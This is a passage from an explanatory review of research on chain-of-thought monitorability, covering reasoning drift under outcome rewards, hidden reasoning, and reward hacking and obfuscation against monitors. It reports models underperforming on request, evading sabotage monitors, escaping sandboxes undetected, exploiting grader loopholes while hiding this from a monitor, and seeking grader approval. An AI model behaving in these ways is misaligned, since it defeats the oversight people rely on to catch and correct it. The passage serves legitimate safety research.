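Two of the theorems compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example chains and answers. Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and a fine-tuning run as any sequence whose cross-entropy with the example data never rises. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln π over the examples, so it is high when the model assigns them low probability. The proofs also assume a finite vocabulary, finite lengths, and a non-zero probability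 for every possible output.

Under these assumptions, there is no upper limit on how far the reasoning chains in an RLVR run can drift from human language, provided that the answers don't get worse, because the reward depends on how often the model gives the right answer. Fine-tuning does have a finite limit. A model that drifted too far would assign very low probability to the human-written examples, which would raise its cross-entropy.

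The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Suppose one output makes up a thousandth of the example data, and the cross-entropy of whole outputs starts at 10. The rule that cross-entropy never rises guarantees only that the model gives that output a probability of at least e^−10,000, which is effectively zero. A finite limit can therefore still allow enormous drift. Meanwhile, the definition of an RLVR run includes sequences that no real algorithm would follow. Real updates start from a model that writes ordinary language, and many versions of GRPO penalise distance from that starting model. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a fine-tuning run may drift more than an RLVR run on the same task, and that RLVR allows drift but does not in itself cause it.

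They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. From this they conclude that developers can't keep chains of thought monitorable without harming performance when training models on tasks at the frontier.

The proof depends on the answers as well as the reasoning. Expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best answer. But people sometimes give wrong answers, so H assigns those some probability, and LD grows without limit as the model's probability of giving them approaches zero. Suppose people get a question right 80% of the time, and a model writes the same chains as people but gets the answer right more often. Its chains are as readable as theirs, but its LD is at least 0.43 if it is right 99% of the time, at least 0.88 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%.

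Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still counts. On a problem too hard for most people, human chains would usually lead to wrong answers. If a model wrote those chains and then gave right answers, they argue, its words would no longer mean what they used to mean. But the model might instead be ignoring the chain and getting the answer from its activations. It could also do better by writing a correct argument in clear English that few people would have thought of. The definition counts a model that reliably does this as having drifted, because it no longer writes the failed attempts that people would. So the theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning has to lower reward.

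The theorem also doesn't specify how much performance would drop, which Sullivan and Koller expect to depend on the task. They cite the slight drop caused by DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with the theorem, but they have not yet tested the theorem in their own experiments.

### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

If RLVR only permits drift, something else must cause it, and Sullivan and Koller suggest that the cause is a task that is new to the model. On a familiar task, training can simply make an existing way of reasoning more common. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, so the language should hardly change. On an unfamiliar task, the model has to discover new behaviour, and it may start using language in new ways as it does so.

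They tested this on grade-school word problems with three very small models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They ran RLVR five times and fine-tuning five times on each model. To measure legibility, they cut each finished chain at ten points and gave the fragments, without the question, to three other small models. A chain counted as more legible if those models could guess the answer the original model went on to give. The last column below is the area between the legibility curves for the two kinds of training. A negative number means the RLVR chains were harder to follow.

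| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The untrained models kept inventing new questions after answering the real one, so the first column also includes cases where the model gave the right answer and then added others. By this measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and only their reasoning chains became harder to follow. Comparing runs with similar accuracy gave almost the same differences.

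This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its familiarity with the task. A stronger test would train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. The legibility measure also can't separate strange language from bad reasoning. If a chain is in plain English but its answer doesn't follow from its steps, a reader will still struggle to guess the answer. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could be an ordinary mistake that a human pupil might also make.

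Separately trained copies of each model also read one another's chains. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR copies understood one another's chains less well than the fine-tuned copies did, even though the RLVR copies had all trained on the same problems. Each run had apparently changed the model's reasoning in a different way. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor can read a model's reasoning just because both were trained on the same tasks.

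The drift in these small models was mild. For comparison, the paper quotes a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that METR found during an evaluation. The passage includes the phrases "forging above" and "Ear illusions" shortly before the model starts writing code.

### Reasoning that stays in the activations

Drift still leaves written reasoning to read, but a model that does more of its reasoning internally writes less of it down, and what it does write can be perfectly clear. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how each stage of development at OpenAI affects two proxies for monitorability. The first, no-CoT capability, is what a model can do without writing a chain of thought. The second, CoT controllability, is how well it can control what the chain contains. A model with high no-CoT capability can leave reasoning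 out because it doesn't need to write it, while one with high CoT controllability could leave things out on purpose.

They found that no-CoT capability increases as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the network after its original training on large amounts of text, known as pretraining, and before any reinforcement learning. Its perplexity on a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)]

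If the model gave every token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8. Lower is better, and reducing perplexity is more or less the purpose of pretraining. The link with unwritten reasoning makes sense because good predictions sometimes require calculations that the model doesn't write down. To predict what comes after "17 × 23 =", a network has to do the multiplication before it writes the next token.

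draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation and calls on all the leading companies to publish their figures. A correlation can't show whether perplexity itself matters or whether it stands in for size and data. For the question of rewards this hardly matters, since all of these belong to pretraining, before anyone scores a final answer.

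Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. One candidate is the looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. A network with 60 layers normally performs at most 60 sequential steps per token. If it ran 20 of those layers three extra times, it could perform 120. Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether this has anything to do with hiding chains of thought. Looping can reduce how much the model needs to write, but it doesn't remove anything from the text.

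### Control over the chain

The OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and data written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This was surprising because OpenAI had reported almost the reverse eight months earlier.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described more than 13,000 tasks that each combined a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. Across 13 reasoning models, the share of chains that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the chain that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. They followed it only slightly more often when told that someone was monitoring the chain.

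Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer and as they were trained further. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that models probably couldn't yet disguise their reasoning well enough to be a major risk, but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

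The two findings can both be true. A run that rewards only mathematical answers doesn't reinforce a model's ability to follow style instructions, and its chains may settle into one fixed style. Commercial training covers many more kinds of task, and a model that learns to follow instructions in its responses might also follow them in its chains. It might also learn to do this from chains written by earlier models. These are guesses, but they suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning on control depends on what the training rewards, and that one small mathematics run was a poor guide to commercial models.

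Obeying an instruction to write in lowercase is also very different from concealing a plan. OpenAI used such instructions because it had no models that naturally pursued bad goals to test, and it noted that the tasks could overestimate or underestimate the control needed to conceal a plan.

### The models of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra has far more control over its chain of thought than the models in the March study. It followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain. Astra succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

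Merely telling Astra about a monitor can also make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to the card as quoted by Gizmodo. Shorter chains are usually harder to monitor, as *Monitoring Monitorability*, which presents OpenAI's evaluation suite, found in earlier models. But length can't explain the whole decline in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths", even for a monitor with access to the model's actions as well as its chain.

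OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference is somewhat too reassuring, because a model sabotaging a hard task could write out the innocent parts in full and leave only the short, incriminating decision unwritten. The chain of thought would reveal the harm only if the harmful part itself needed working out.

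The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found the same trend in models from several companies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model tested could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

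That is nearly a sevenfold jump, though some of it may not be real. In the OpenAI system card, AISI cautioned about an earlier version of the estimate because some of the test problems might have been in Astra's training data, in which case it could have recalled answers instead of working them out. This distinction matters less for monitoring, because the chain shows no working in either case.

AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without being told to. In a separate test, it told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts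 it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The models' awareness of being tested makes all such results harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. Because monitorability has declined at more than one company, a single mistake in Astra's training is less likely to be the cause.

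### How much of this comes from the reward

Nobody has published a breakdown of the decline by cause. Astra differs from Sol in its pretraining, its reinforcement learning and probably its architecture, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference contributed. The evidence does support a rough account of what each cause contributed.

Language drift is the part of the problem most closely tied to outcome rewards, since imitating human examples produced less of it in the two models that had the most to learn. But the reward alone isn't enough to cause it, since Claude's chains were far more legible than R1's in 2025 and Qwen's barely drifted. Greater capability without a chain comes mainly from pretraining, sometimes with help from the architecture. A model's control over its chain appears to depend on reinforcement learning, model-written data, and model size.

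These causes interact, because pretraining changes the effect of a given reward. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it relies on its chain of thought and 40% when it doesn't. In a group of attempts split evenly between the two, GRPO pushes the model strongly towards relying on the chain. Now suppose better pretraining raises the 40% to 88% while the reward function stays the same. By the formula for two kinds of reasoning, the push falls to about a sixteenth of its former size. This would explain why an outcome reward could keep reasoning in the text for one generation of models but not the next.

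Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get smarter. That seems likely if developers continue as they are, but developers could also reward the reasoning itself, which the outcome check ignores. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a training stage that rewards chains for carrying information about the model's own output, measured as mutual information. This improved monitorability in three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it needed no monitor or labelled examples. However, a private code that fully determined the output would score as well as a clear explanation, so this reward could get models to write down their reasoning again without ensuring that anyone can read it.

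## What changes when the reward depends on appearances

When a task has no stored answer, developers rely on a judge, which can only score what it sees. If the reward drops only for visible flaws, a model gets a higher reward by hiding them.

### What it pays to do with a flaw

Suppose a model's argument has a weak step that leads to the right answer 60% of the time. The model could try to fix the step, which works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves a wrong answer with the flaw visible. It could also show the weak step as it is, or rely on it but omit it from the response.

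Two judges without an answer key approve any response in which they notice no flaw. One is fallible and notices 80% of visible flaws but only 10% of hidden ones. The other notices every flaw. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

| What the model does | Exact answer check | Fallible judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Shows the flaw | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
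| Omits the flaw | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |

The answer check gives the same reward whether a response shows flawed reasoning or omits it. Under the fallible judge, omitting the flawed reasoning gets more than four times as much reward as showing it, and also more than an honest attempt to fix it.

That last result depends on the numbers. Let v be the share of visible flaws that the judge notices, h the share of hidden ones, and s the chance that a repair works. Fixing earns 1 − v × (1 − s) and omitting earns 1 − h, so fixing pays better only when

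h > v × (1 − s)

For fixing to earn more reward than hiding here, the judge would have to notice more than 24% of hidden flaws, or the repair would have to work more than 87.5% of the time. Hiding therefore has the greatest advantage on problems that the model can't yet solve properly. A judge that gets better only at noticing visible flaws can increase that advantage. If it notices all of them (v = 1), the 24% threshold rises to 30%, because failed repairs now always lose the reward.

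### People who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this incentive with real people. (A different Wen led the study of correct reasoning under RLVR.) RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on a reward that stands in for human ratings. The models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a DeepSeek coding model of the same size, were small and are now old.

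The Llama model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The team trained it in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two models, and the other from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task.

The DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so it imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had written two or three simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for that problem, out of an average of 34. The correlation between this substitute and human verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between two people.

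Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw responses from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong responses approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
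| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of problems. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes per question in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

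For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong responses misled people far less often. The other models' results therefore come from the gap between their reward and correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Before training, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to recognise. One began by defending option A and ended by defending B. The trained model argued more consistently, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so the students found them hard to read and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was easier to recognise as wrong.

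Evaluators with hours instead of minutes would presumably have caught more flaws. The models wrote no separate chain of thought, so the experiment concerns flaws hidden in the response itself. The reward for programs came from running two tests, without a human or learned judge, so an automatic check that covers too little can also reward misleading responses.

### Three tasks with a loophole

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied this incentive in models that write a chain of thought, using an automated monitor instead of the human evaluators. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three environments, each with a loophole that let a wrong output earn the full task reward.

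In the coding environment, the model wrote short Python programs and was shown two of the three tests. The task reward depended only on those two, so a program that hard-coded their answers would earn it. In the mathematics environment, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the formalisation environment, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a trivial statement with a different meaning would also earn the reward.

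To help the models find the loopholes, the team first trained the coding model on examples of cheating and told the mathematics model in its prompt that negative numbers would earn higher rewards. These experiments therefore can't show how often cheating arises without such help.

The monitor was another Qwen model of the same size. It read the problem and the chain of thought, but not the final output, and judged whether the model was cheating. The team compared four rewards:

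- The task reward alone.
- The task reward plus a reward when the monitor found no cheating.
- Both of these plus a reward when the monitor's verdict was correct. This requires knowing which outputs really are cheating, so it serves as a best case.
- The first two plus a reward for mutual information, a measure of how much the chain of thought tells a reader about the output.

Each cell below shows the monitor's accuracy at the end of training, followed by the share of outputs in which the model cheated.

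| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 92% / 96% | 32% / 99% | 16% / 85% |
| Task + monitor | 28% / 72% | 6% / 97% | 1% / 98% |
| Task + monitor + correct verdicts | 94% / 5% | 94% / 1% | 81% / 6% |
| Task + monitor + mutual information | 89% / 12% | 94% / 1% | 51% / 26% |

With the task reward alone, the coding model cheated almost every time, and the monitor nearly always detected it. In mathematics and formalisation, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the reward did not depend on the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues conclude that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the chain of thought.

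A model's chain of thought can lose its connection to the output even without a reward for hiding, because the model can give a negative number without working anything out. This happened in many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles. Earlier training on cheating examples may have kept the coding model's chains more revealing, but the experiment didn't test this.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret here, because it depends on how common cheating is. In the formalisation environment under the task reward alone, a monitor that approved everything would be right 15% of the time, and the actual monitor was right 16% of the time. When that experiment was repeated with Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT, accuracy fell from 73% to 17% while cheating rose from 6% to 83%. A monitor that never noticed any cheating could have produced most of that fall.

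The accuracy and cheating rates together bound the share of cheating that the monitor caught. In coding, it caught at least 92% under the task reward alone and at most 40% once its approval earned reward. In mathematics, the share fell from almost a third to at most 7%. Both drops are large, regardless of how the amount of cheating changed. In formalisation, the monitor may have caught very little under either reward, so that environment provides weaker evidence of concealment.

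The monitor reward discouraged some cheating in coding, where the share of genuine solutions rose from 3% to 25%. In mathematics, it rose only from 0.6% to 1.4%. We would expect this difference from the payoff table because, before training, the Qwen model could solve about 69% of the coding problems on its first try but only 7% of the mathematics problems. Solving problems honestly was therefore a realistic way to earn the monitor reward only in coding.

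### Rewarding information about the output

Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let q be the question, c the chain of thought and a the final output. The information that the chain carries about the output, beyond what the question already reveals, is

I(a; c | q) = average of [ln P(a | q, c) − ln P(a | q)]

where the average runs over questions and over the chains and outputs that the model writes. The first term uses the output's probability after the chain that led to it. The second uses its probability averaged over all the chains the model might have written.

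Nobody can average over every possible chain, so Anwar and colleagues average over the 16 attempts in a GRPO group. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.097 and the estimate is ln(0.8 / 0.097), or about 2.1. If its probability is 0.8 after all 16 chains, the estimate is 0. To earn this reward, a chain has to make its own output more likely than the other chains do on average.

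The team divides the estimate by the output's length so that long outputs don't gain an advantage, then multiplies it by a constant and caps the result. The calculation requires no labels or monitor.

A theorem connects mutual information to monitoring. Let y be the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats, and suppose that it depends only on the question and the output. Reading the chain as well as the question can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most

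√(2 × I(y; c | q))

If the chain carries 0.02 units of information about cheating, for example, the gain from reading it can't exceed 20 percentage points, and if it carries none, the gain is zero.

The reward, however, uses information about the whole output, which splits into two parts:

I(a; c | q) = I(y; c | q) + I(a; c | q, y)

Only the first part helps the monitor. A chain could determine every variable name in a program, making the second part large, and still give no clue whether the program cheats. Information about the output is therefore necessary for the chain to help a monitor, but not sufficient.

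Real monitors can also fall short of the ideal one. A monitor may fail to predict the model's output from the chain, which the team calls the information gap. Or it may misjudge the output even after predicting it correctly, which they call elicitation error.

In the experiments, the information reward greatly reduced cheating. Genuine solutions reached 71% in coding, 19% in mathematics and 23% in formalisation. Training on a reward without the loophole gave 78%, 24% and 34%, so the information reward recovered most of the loss without anyone having to find the loophole. It probably worked because the loopholes make outputs hard to connect to particular chains. For instance, if all 16 attempts end in the same trivial Lean statement, no chain is more informative about that statement than the others.

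The information reward prevented a lot of cheating, but it is less clear that it helped the monitor catch the cheating that remained. Under this reward, the monitor was right 89% of the time in coding, 94% in mathematics and 51% in formalisation. A monitor that approved everything would have been right about 88%, 99% and 74% of the time.

Another measure gives some support. A language model used the method of Emmons and colleagues to score the chains from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely they set out the reasoning behind the answer. In coding, coverage was 0.8 with the task reward alone, 1.7 when the monitor reward was added, and 2.6 when the information reward was added too. In formalisation, coverage rose from about 1 to 2.5.

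The mathematics scores, though, show that judging chains by how they read can be misleading. With the monitor reward, the chains were clear and seemed fairly complete, but they were almost useless for detecting the cheating. Adding the reward raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, and legibility was nearly perfect throughout, but the monitor's accuracy fell from 32% to 6%.

Mutual information isn't a reliable measure of monitorability either. With the loophole closed, the mathematics model's estimate was about −0.01, yet the monitor was right 90% of the time. True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate from a few attempts can. In the final figures for the Qwen models, the estimate was lower with the monitor reward only in mathematics, although the team writes that the reward lowered it in all three environments.

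### Whether models would game the information reward

The simplest way to raise the information score would be to copy the output into the chain. In formalisation, 53% of the chains contained the complete output, compared with none when the team trained on a reward without the loophole. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as drafting, because the copied statement typically began a little over halfway through the chain and the model sometimes revised it. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points in every environment, so copying doesn't explain that accuracy, though it may explain part of the information score.

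They also trained GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA science questions and told it about the reward. In one prompt, they wrote that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge model found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of responses. The team concludes that current models mostly don't game the reward, but the jump in repeated answers suggests that a model can adapt to it without writing out a plan to do so.

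The reward had a drawback in this experiment too. Under an ordinary prompt, the model trained with it answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 91% for a model trained on the task alone.

In a harder test on simple equations, Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model directly for getting the monitor to predict its answers wrongly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the information reward helped, but the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the chains. Changing the monitor's instructions as well almost fully restored its accuracy. One run with a smaller model had the highest information score of all, but the monitor rejected nearly every chain and the model's own accuracy collapsed. The score uses the trained model's probabilities, so it can reward chains written in a code that only that model understands. Scoring the chain with the monitor's probabilities might fix this, but Anwar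 and colleagues leave that for later work.

### Predicting when a reward does harm

The monitor reward did so much damage because it conflicted with the task reward. The task rewardncouraged the model to use the loophole, while the monitor reward encouraged it to write a chain with no sign of the loophole. A model that couldn't solve the problem could get both rewards only if its chain didn't reveal that its output used the loophole.

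Researchers distinguish rewards that conflict in this way from aligned and orthogonal ones. An aligned reward encourages reasoning that the task also requires, such as writing out a calculation the model needs. An orthogonal reward targets something that hardly affects the task. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language comes close, since it lowered performance only slightly. By this reasoning, the most harm should occur when the task reward encourages behaviour that a reward on the chain of thought discourages the model from showing.

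A reward's category can depend on the rest of the training. If the loophole were closed, only an honest solution would earn the task reward, and the same monitor reward would be close to orthogonal. But developers often add a monitor because they suspect loopholes they haven't found, so they may not learn that two rewards conflict until a model has exploited the conflict.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't eliminate the risk. Experiments have produced obfuscation by putting pressure on the reasoning and, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports, on outputs alone.

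Korbak and colleagues described several indirect routes in 2025. The same network writes the chain and the response, so training the response to look good can also change the style of the chain. If human raters can see the chain, it may influence their preferences, and a reward model fitted to those preferences carries them into later training even if it never reads a chain. Developers may also use a monitor to find and repair loopholes between training runs. The remaining loopholes will then tend to be those that models exploit without saying so.

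These routes qualify the earlier conclusion about exact answer checks, because a commercial model usually also gets rewards for helpfulness, safety and style.

### Whether models learn to aim at the grader

None of this requires a model to know anything about its grader. But a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Such a model could hide a new kind of flaw the first time it expected the grader to penalise it, without many rounds of training on that flaw.

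*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Such cases are suggestive, but a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, or act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. Ordinary behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

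The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo, therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They wrote synthetic articles, papers and textbooks and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. Then

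grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the opposing authority would have a negative gap. Both sets of documents discuss comprehensions, so any effect of merely reading about them should largely cancel out.

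The team applied this to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities stayed small, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The pattern extended from coding style to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents had described the grader as rewarding honesty or task completion by any means, much more so than the early checkpoint's.

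The researchers tested the measure on models with known tendencies. A version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less strongly. The researchers also trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please.

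This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more responsive to what it believed graders wanted, but it doesn't show why. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal. A late checkpoint might also learn more readily from documents about graders because it has been graded for so long, and the flat gaps for the other authorities don't rule that out.

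The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This is weak evidence against the o3 result, because it was one person's course project and the training of Olmo 3 and o3 probably differed greatly in scale and kinds of task. But it suggests that RLVR alone needn't produce reward-seeking, and others can check the finding because Olmo 3's checkpoints are open, unlike OpenAI's.

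According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor of the model's activations that detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behavior. A model could be aware of its grader and still ignore it. These findings make reward-seeking in other companies' models more plausible, but they don't measure it.

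Reward-seeking would also weaken the tests that developers use to find it. A model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty would score well on an honesty test, but might behave differently when it expected no grading. Training the model against dishonest behaviour might teach it only that graders now penalise that behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model.

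### Advice to developers

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and safety organisations, recommended that developers build good tests of monitorability and publish the results and methods in the system cards that accompany new models. They also recommended that developers weigh the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

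The group did not ask developers to preserve monitorability in every case. If monitorability declined during training, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. But if rewarding the reasoning itself greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, the developer might reasonably accept the loss. To make that decision, the developer has to measure both effects, and the improvement in alignment could seem larger than it is if the model has merely learned to look better to its judge.

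They made no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Users who saw it could spot and report problems, but embarrassing passages could also lead developers to train the model to write chains of thought that look safe.

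## Scoring individual steps

Developers who reward the reasoning usually score it one step at a time. An outcome reward gives a false step in a successful solution the same credit as the valid steps around it, and separate scores could correct that. A person can mark each step as right or wrong, or software can estimate how much it improves the chance of reaching the right answer, but some steps do well on only one of these measures.

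### Labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4. They labelled a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to check and made progress towards the answer, neutral if it met all of these conditions except making progress, and negative otherwise. For most solutions, they stopped labelling at the first negative step.

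The team used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), a network that estimates after each step how likely that step is to be correct. They multiplied the estimates to score each solution, then picked the highest-scoring of many attempts. The chosen attempts reached the right answer on 78.2% of a set of mathematics problems that were hard at the time. On 234 recent exam questions, they reached it 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for attempts chosen by a reward model trained only on final answers.

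These figures count right answers, so they don't show whether the chosen solutions were sound. Lightman and colleagues also never used the PRM's scores as a reward to train the solution-writing model, so they couldn't see how it would respond. The labels probably covered few flawed solutions with right answers, because the team mostly chose wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM rated highly, to learn more from each label. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer.

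### Labels from the chance of success

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to get step labels from answer checks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. Let V_t be the chance of eventual success after the first t steps:

V_t = P(right answer | q, steps 1 … t)

To estimate it, software gives the partial solution to a language model, the completer, which finishes it several times. The share of right answers is the estimate. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

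A_t = V_t − V_t₋₁

Suppose a model solves (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 in 40% of its attempts (an invented figure). In one attempt, it makes a mistake in the second step and corrects it in the third.

| What the model writes | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | |
| Expands the brackets: −x² − x + 6 = 4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Moves the 4 with the wrong sign: −x² − x + 10 = 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
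| Finds the slip and corrects it: x² + x − 2 = 0 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Gives x = 1 and x = −2 | 1 | +0.1 |

With a baseline of 0.4, an outcome reward would give every step an advantage of +0.6, including the mistaken one. If each step is scored separately, the advantages add up to 0.6 because the intermediate values cancel, but the mistaken step gets −0.3 even though the final answer is right.

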